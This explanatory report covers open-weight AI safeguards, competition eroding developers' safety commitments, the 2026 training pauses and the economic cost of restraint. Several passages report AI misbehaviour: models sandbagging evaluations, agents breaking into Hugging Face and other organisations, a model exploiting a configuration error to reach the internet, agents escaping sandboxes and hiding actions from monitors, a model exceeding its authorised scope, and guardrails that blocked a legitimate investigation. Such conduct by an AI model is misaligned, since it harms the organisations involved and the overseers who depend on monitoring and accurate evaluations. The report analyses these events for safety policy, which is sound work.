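The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering documents about hazardous biology from its training data. Researchers judge safeguards like this by how many steps of further training it takes to restore the dangerous capability. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that methods applied after the main training withstand a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best, and that filtering improves on that about tenfold.

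*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, or 305 million tokens of text. The paper tests the method on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse specifically at virus-related tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging because people worry most about large models. Even so, the paper describes safeguarding open models as an unsolved problem.

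A developer has to decide before training whether to filter the training data. If it decides to filter only afterward, it has to train a replacement model, and if it has already published the original, the replacement won't remove existing copies. Casper adds that it is hard to remove the right documents from an enormous collection without also removing useful ones.

Filtering may also become less effective over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that capable AI agents can do engineering work that would otherwise require expertise from an attacker. The remaining obstacle would be the cost of computing power. A safeguard that was strong enough at publication could therefore become ineffective, and the developer can't update copies it doesn't control.

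### The lag behind closed models

Open models usually reach a given level of capability some months after the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks this lag in *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for cyberattack skills.

| Measurement | Type of capability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
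| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's earlier internal tests put the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months, so by AISI's measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch's figures for general capability don't show a narrowing. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. That would turn a gap of four months into seven or eight. The paper also says that some private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for testers can degrade the models' performance.

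If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, defenders have until an open model catches up to prepare for attackers who face no monitoring. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time. Epoch has also found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. By then, watching large data centres would no longer reveal who is using that capability.

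Whether a few months is enough depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Sending updates out sooner would help, and a software company can probably arrange that within months. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects defence against an engineered pandemic to take several years even in the best case. Governments that wait until a closed model has shown the danger would start work on that defence years too late.

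### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Soon afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that publishing the weights of a model above that level of danger could still do more good than harm.

Greenblatt estimated that such open models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if companies offered them only from their own servers and with good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. By his figures, COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point rise would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a rise of about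 0.33 points or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. The estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack, and Greenblatt called it very uncertain.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this economically, publication would have to raise world output by 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if companies only hosted them. Greenblatt doubted that it would, so he would have judged publication harmful if these were its only effects.

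But Greenblatt was more worried about AI takeover, which he thought was roughly 30% likely. He expected perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models freely and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these effects would lower the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths caused by open weights.

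Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, so a year of publishing model weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. The table shows how this fraction changes with the two main estimates.

| Share of humanity expected to die from later risks | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths | Reduction needed to offset 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
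| 20% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% |

Even someone who put the chance of takeover killing people at a hundredth of Greenblatt's estimate would need only a 0.6% reduction in the later toll. That makes his conclusion less sensitive to that estimate, but publication would cause twice as many deaths if it instead raised the later toll by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt noted that open models could help outsiders advance AI capabilities in general, which he considered probably harmful. His conclusion therefore depends on whether publication slightly raises or slightly lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

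One critic doubted the research benefit, writing that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with versions of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that continues, companies could publish small models, filter the virology out of their training data at little commercial cost, and preserve most of the benefit. Others replied that researchers do use models of 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones as their tools improved.

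Greenblatt also said that publication would bring much less benefit if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of publication prevents 300,000 expected deaths from later risks and causes 100,000 from pandemics, for a net gain of 200,000 lives. A programme that let outside researchers retrain and inspect the model on the developer's servers would save more lives on balance if it provided more than two thirds of the research benefit without the pandemic deaths. The developer could also stop the access later. But companies would have to offer this access and not shut out researchers who embarrass them.

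Greenblatt didn't advocate publishing such models, and said a company that published them on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He wanted any company planning to publish to test its models seriously, filter out virology data and press publicly for better DNA screening.

He would also change his verdict for more capable models. He expected publication to be bad on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less confident about models that could greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but thought publishing them would probably be bad. He also opposed publishing models that revealed important advances in AI methods not yet known to other leading developers. But if researchers largely solved AI misalignment, he might favour publishing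 even very capable models.

These thresholds help only if developers notice when a model crosses one. Another participant in the discussion worried that a dangerous model could deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, and that the developer would then publish its weights. A company that had kept the weights private could fix the mistake when it found out.

### Competition, defence and dispersed power

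Supporters of open weights expect larger everyday benefits than Greenblatt does. According to the industry letter, start-ups and universities can build on a published model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. A customer with its own copy also isn't locked in to one provider. Casper, who works to make these models safer, says that they spread power and enable safety research, and that these benefits are hard to overstate.

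Nobody has good figures for the economic effect of publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national output in the long run. If open weights contributed a twentieth as much, they would reach the lower end of the range that Greenblatt doubted. But the relevant benefit is only what people would lose if companies hosted the most dangerous models and kept publishing the rest. That is probably far less than the total benefit of open models.

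Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried advanced closed models. Their guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted there responds that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Amodei thinks attackers may have a particularly large advantage in biology, so the defensive argument is stronger for software than for pandemics.

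Keeping weights closed can have lasting effects too. If only a few companies or one government controlled the most capable AI, they might use it to make their position permanent. Open models make that harder, but they can't guarantee a balance of power, because the owner of the largest data centres can still run more copies of a model than anyone else.

### The precedent argument

Some people oppose publishing even fairly safe models because they expect it to make later, more dangerous releases harder to stop. Businesses build products on open models and then lobby to protect them. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with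 existing models.

Greenblatt wasn't persuaded. He thought campaigners would have to oppose a popular cause, including releases that might be beneficial, for a win he considered doubtful and not very important. He also guessed that companies and governments would probably not want to publish models dangerous enough for him to object to, though he allowed that they might underestimate what a model could do.

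A partial test came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models and that dozens of companies quickly signed a letter defending them. Some people accused Anthropic, which hadn't signed, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks similarly warned that stricter scrutiny could entrench the largest companies.

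In August the White House drew up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the review exempts open models made by American companies. By November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted that use. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* says the plan was milder because officials did not want to anger industry or Beijing. It names Airbnb, whose customer service runs on Alibaba's Qwen, among the companies that would be affected.

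The precedent argument looks right about the politics, since open models had gained powerful defenders by the time a government considered restricting them. Greenblatt was also right that the fight is politically damaging, because Amodei had to deny publicly that he had ever wanted a ban. But earlier opposition in the United States probably wouldn't have changed much. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open models are Chinese, and an American precedent wouldn't have bound Moonshot or Alibaba.

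The economic side of the argument is weaker than it first appears. If a government orders a company to withdraw a hosted model, every customer loses the service. If it stops the next open release, Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen and loses only the improvement. Because published weights are permanent, stopping further releases does somewhat less economic harm, though customers who expected regular upgrades would still object.

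Campaigners can also ask for something narrower than a ban, such as the mandatory safety tests Amodei wants for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with the results determining what a developer may do. People could support such tests without believing that today's open models are harmful, which avoids Greenblatt's main complaint. The American exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials might later review open models whose capabilities increase sharply. Testing would have to include Chinese developers to be effective, and Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

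### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers choose how openly to release a model based on how safe they can show it to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as they can now apply for health and genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment without access to the weights. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

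A developer can close a sandbox at any time, but can't be sure of getting back a file it has given to a verified researcher. Suppose 500 researchers have a copy and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is about 39% a year, and after one leak the model is effectively public. Verified downloads therefore suit models that would do limited harm if they leaked. For more dangerous models, a developer would have to rely on the sandbox and accept that some research will be slower.

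Casper describes another possibility, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. Users could adapt much of the model while the developer kept the ability to monitor or withdraw it. Researchers still have to show that this is secure, efficient and competitive with ordinary open models.

A developer could also host a model for several months before publishing its weights, but what it learns by waiting is worth little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, but *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Tiers would therefore work much better as a shared standard than as one company's policy.

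Such a standard would need reliable tests, including tests of what a model can do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards. Few developers run them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. Without such tests, a developer has little basis for deciding which tier its model belongs in.

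## Competition and the weakening of safety commitments

When a developer delays a model's release to run more tests, its rivals can use those weeks to gain ground. Competition therefore shrinks safety budgets, even when every developer would prefer that they all spend more on safety.

### Why developers spend less than they would all prefer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each decide what percentage of their computing power to spend on safety. Each point that any of them spends makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each of the four. The direct cost rises with the square of the spending, because a developer buys the cheapest measures first. A developer also loses 1 in business for every point by which it outspends the average of its rivals, and gains 1 for every point by which it underspends them. If developer $i$ spends $t_i$, its payoff is

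$$b\,(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4) - \tfrac{1}{2}t_i^2 - k\,(t_i - \bar{t}),$$

where $b$ is 2, $k$ is 1 and $\bar{t}$ is the rivals' average. Each developer does best by spending $b - k$, or 1%, whatever the others do. If all four had to choose one common level, they would choose $4b$, or 8%.

| Spending on safety | Payoff to a developer at 8% | Payoff to a developer at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 1% | – | 7.5 |
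| One at 8%, three at 1% | −17 | about 24 |
| Three at 8%, one at 1% | about 16 | 56.5 |
| All four at 8% | 32 | – |

All four developers would be much better off if each spent 8% rather than 1%. But if one developer moves to 8% alone, its payoff drops from 7.5 to −17, and a developer that breaks an agreement to spend 8% gains 24.5.

Lost business explains only part of the shortfall. If $k$ were zero, each developer would still spend only 2%, because it would ignore the benefit to the other three. Competition for customers halves that to 1%. If customers switched more readily and $k$ rose to 2, the developers would spend nothing. A developer far ahead of the others has a $k$ close to zero, so it spends more on safety. A rule that binds all four has a similar effect, since nobody loses business when everyone spends the same.

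Governments face similar incentives. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term *Regulation Sacrifice* for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good reason not to expect much from deregulation, but it is less reassuring to a government considering slowing down alone, because a rival that catches up quickly could also overtake it quickly. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation.

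### How small risks add up

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose every developer will release a model only if it adds no more than one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If ten releases each add exactly one point, every release passes the test, but together they raise the chance by ten points.

If $R_n$ is the total risk after $n$ releases, the developers have checked only that

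$$R_n - R_{n-1} \le 1,$$

which sets no limit on $R_n$. The tenth developer compares a world at ten points with a world at nine, because the first nine releases have become part of the baseline. A limit of five points on the total would have stopped the sixth release.

The developers may still have been right to release their models. If each release also brought benefits worth 1.5 points, the ten together would do more good than harm. But the benefits may not add up the way the risks do. A tenth model similar to nine already on sale may be worth very little to customers, even if it gives attackers another set of safeguards to test for weaknesses.

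The opposite problem arises when one model can replace another. Suppose an attacker needs only one dangerous model, and any of the ten would raise the risk by ten points. Once the first is available, the other nine add nothing. If each developer is sure that somebody else will release such a model, even the first to release one can estimate its own marginal risk as zero. The ten estimates then add up to zero, although the models together raise the risk by ten points. That increase would remain in full unless all ten models were withdrawn.

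The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers arguments that the company's own risks look lower when compared with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid the risks from a rival's model, but the rival can. If the rival makes the same argument about Anthropic, each company treats the other's risks as fixed even though the other could reduce them.

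Anthropic has adopted some protection against this, through rules that make the industry's total risk visible but don't limit it. If the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the total risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

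### Clauses that let developers relax safeguards

Some companies have written marginal-risk reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in one of these areas if a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025.

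Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a similar clause in a footnote. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer needs such an exception for the most demanding measures, because it treats them as recommendations for the whole industry.

| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival must have done | Developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Nothing |
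| What the company may do | Lower its required safeguards in that area | Lower its required safeguards | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendations |
| Main conditions | Confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise overall risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate | Publish its reasoning, and get board and trust approval if marginal risk is a major part of it |

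OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, and must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote allowed it to respond to what a rival was about to do, and set no minimum for its remaining safeguards.

However, staying more protective than a careless rival may not require much. Suppose a developer's safeguards score 80 out of 100, and a rival whose safeguards score 10 releases an equally dangerous model. The developer could lower its score to 11 and still be more protective. It would also have to judge that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, but attackers who can already use the rival's model may gain little from a second one. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for every developer whose policy contains such a clause.

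Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from dangerous models that other companies have deployed as one factor in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Other companies' models can therefore affect a decision without OpenAI having to announce a change.

OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

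### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company with such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

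By version 2.2, Anthropic had specified in detail what it would do if it couldn't immediately provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed. These safeguards protect against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that offered the same assurance. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to take the strongest of these steps.

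Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, having estimated that ASL-3 security would occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that it had been able to implement the safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

Anthropic no longer believed that it could do the same at higher levels. One reason was that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. This left the company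 with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

Meanwhile, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

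Anthropic could have nominally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Instead, version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

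Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It had not reached the levels where the cost of keeping its promise would exceed its budget, but it gave up the promise because it expected that to happen. In its favour, a promise that a company is likely to break gives outsiders false confidence, and Anthropic explained the change openly. But an unconditional promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Withdrawing it beforehand gives rivals less reason to think that anyone will stop, so they can expect to lose more ground if they stop themselves.

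*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The footnote in version 2.2 supports this. Many people had nevertheless thought the company was binding itself in advance. The old promise was less firm than that, so the change in February was smaller than some headlines suggested.

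Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

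The industry is usually somewhere between these two situations, with several companies close together and some more careful than others, and no promise to delay covers that case. The second promise is also fragile because it depends on every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it, the chance that all five do is only about 33%.

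Anthropic has adjusted its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, though it describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its specific promises don't apply, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to pause.

The July version also changes what counts as a highly capable model. If AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would be steady. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is some evidence that this has not begun. But the change also narrows the circumstances in which either promise to delay would apply.

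### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which doesn't fit a simple story of shrinking safety budgets. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Constantin put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. In one essay's scenario, ten worried employees have 3% of a company's computing power, which would be too little for that monitoring.

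Anthropic made a similar choice after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company again paused training of its most capable models, and during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training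 on 1 October.

The pause also benefited other companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released fixed versions. Rivals could keep training during those 11 days and still benefit from the repair.

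In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside reviewers Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found further weaknesses, including an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By the time a model is finished, the company has already paid most of its development costs, so holding it back means giving up revenue the company could have earned soon.

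Some of the changes lasted beyond the pauses. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its news page, *Safety*, describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. On 18 November it published safeguards covering everything from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops work if its monitors detect a model online. For research work, OpenAI has a mechanism to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

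### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own.

Rivals responded quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and pledged to accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg instead implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own.

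The two companies that made promises chose the step that slows them down the least. Hosting an evaluator in the building takes some staff time and may cause embarrassment, but the developer can keep training at full speed. Slowing down is a greater sacrifice, and no company promised to do that alone. In the example with four developers, a company can adopt the 1% measure by itself but can slow down only if the others do too.

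Evaluators could still make a shared slowdown more likely. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and evaluators working inside those rivals could check. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on strong evidence about competitors, which is hard to get from their public statements.

The White House showed little interest in forcing companies to slow down. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) describes President Trump's first reaction. Later in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, though he also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with six companies. Without government enforcement, the companies would have to rely on one another to keep to a slower pace.

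OpenAI made a more specific proposal around the beginning of December. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. The first check would concern monitorability, which had fallen with Astra. OpenAI also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as one common measure of progress.

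OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and it describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for weakening its promise in February, but OpenAI used the argument to ask for a rule that would also bind OpenAI itself. The proposal still leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check, so rivals can agree with it without knowing what they would have to give up.

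### Whether the larger budgets will last

Incidents can quickly enlarge safety budgets, as happened at more than one company in 2026. It is harder to tell how much of the increase will last. An eleven-day pause is a one-time delay that would use up more than a third of a one-month lead but only about 3% of a one-year lead, so a company well ahead of its rivals could pause that long without changing its priorities. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs, and neither required it to give up its plans for more capable models.

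Monitoring that takes 20% of computing power is stronger evidence, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. That figure may fall for good reasons, as the cost of screening did when Anthropic found a cheaper design. A lower figure would be worrying only if OpenAI monitored less of its models' work or caught fewer problems.

In the example with four developers, suppose an incident frightens one developer into valuing each point of safety spending at 5 instead of 2. It would raise its spending from 1% to 4%. If half of the extra concern disappeared every six months, spending would drop to 2.5% after six months and 1.75% after a year, even if the danger remained the same.

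Some protections a developer adopts in the meantime are likely to last longer than others. Fixing a software flaw costs money once, and the fix keeps working after people have stopped worrying. A training environment without internet access may inconvenience researchers every day, and they may ask for exceptions once the incident has faded from memory. OpenAI adopted both kinds of protection. The new rules were still in place in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, but a rival hadn't yet forced the company to choose between keeping them and keeping its competitive position.

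The companies' written commitments have recovered less than their behaviour. The July version of Anthropic's policy still did not restore its old promise to pause, although the company paused some of its work that summer. Both companies did more than their policies clearly required. That is an encouraging sign about their current leaders, but it gives rivals little to rely on, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

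Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, describes a similar pattern in government. Competition between countries brings in investment and raises capability, which makes rival countries feel less secure and invest more. Public demand for oversight counters this, but it comes late because harm takes time to become visible, and lobbying weakens it as the industry grows. Reddy calls this the *Lagging Brake*. A striking event can shorten the delay. When Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, governments began to consider oversight before deployment.

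The 2026 incidents were the kind that shorten the delay. Agents broke into other organisations' computers, the victims noticed, and the developers could trace what had happened. The incidents also damaged trust in the developers and exposed them to investigations, which gave the companies their own reasons to spend more. If a model quietly did poor safety research, there would be no victim and no date on which to pause, and the budget for catching it might never rise.

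## Economic dependence and the cost of stopping

The pauses of 2026 mainly interrupted the companies' own research. Restricting a model already in use would also impose costs on its customers, and those costs rise as they build more of their work around it. A hospital that tries an AI system on a few patient records can stop using it the same day, but if it later lets go of its records staff, it will have to hire and train replacements first.

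*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett expects the most visible harms of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably still outweigh the harms of restraint. But voters would feel those harms immediately, while the risks would remain uncertain, so a government might reject a justified restriction.

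### What a month without sales costs

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are unaudited. Companies usually calculate them by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so they can overstate what a company will earn.

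A company with annual revenue $R$ that stops selling for $m$ months loses at most $R \times m/12$ in sales during that time.

| Annual revenue | Sales lost in one month | Sales lost in three months |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 billion |
| $70 billion | $5.8 billion | $17.5 billion |

The company would probably lose less than this, because it would save on electricity and some customers would buy later. But the table leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return, as well as what customers themselves lose. If they were willing to pay twice the price, a month without the service would cost them another $5.8 billion in the last row's scenario, unless a competitor could serve them.

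A pause in training costs much less at first than a halt to sales, because the company can keep selling its existing models. Suppose its next model would raise annual sales of $70 billion by 10%. Delaying that model by a month would cost about $0.6 billion, a tenth of the cost of halting sales for a month, and the loss wouldn't begin until the model was due to go on sale. Until then, the company could use some of its idle training chips to serve customers. The cost would grow if rivals kept training and won over its customers with better models. Investors might also react immediately because, as Barnett notes, they have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

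The international agreement Barnett describes uses this difference. Governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models, which would lower the economic cost and the political resistance. This works only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once someone had trained such a model, governments would also have to monitor what people ran on their chips. If they couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and lose the benefits of the safe models too. For the company in the example, the cost of restraint would then rise from $0.6 billion a month to as much as $5.8 billion.

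### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuel use is the best-studied case of an economy coming to depend on something harmful. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) asked why industrial countries kept burning so much fossil fuel when they could apparently save money by burning less. For example, in 1980 the British Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to reduce Britain's energy intensity by 20%. In 1990, after Britain had made those savings, a study found cost-effective ways to reduce it by another 20%.

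Unruh concluded that technologies and institutions had grown up together and now helped keep each other in place, which he called a *techno-institutional complex*. His main example is the car. In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse, because it was noisier, more complicated and more dangerous than steam or electric power. But petrol was very cheap because it was an unwanted by-product of making kerosene, and a few accidents of timing also helped. Once petrol cars dominated, other businesses built roads, service stations and motels to serve them. Technical schools trained mechanics, and universities set up departments of automobile engineering.

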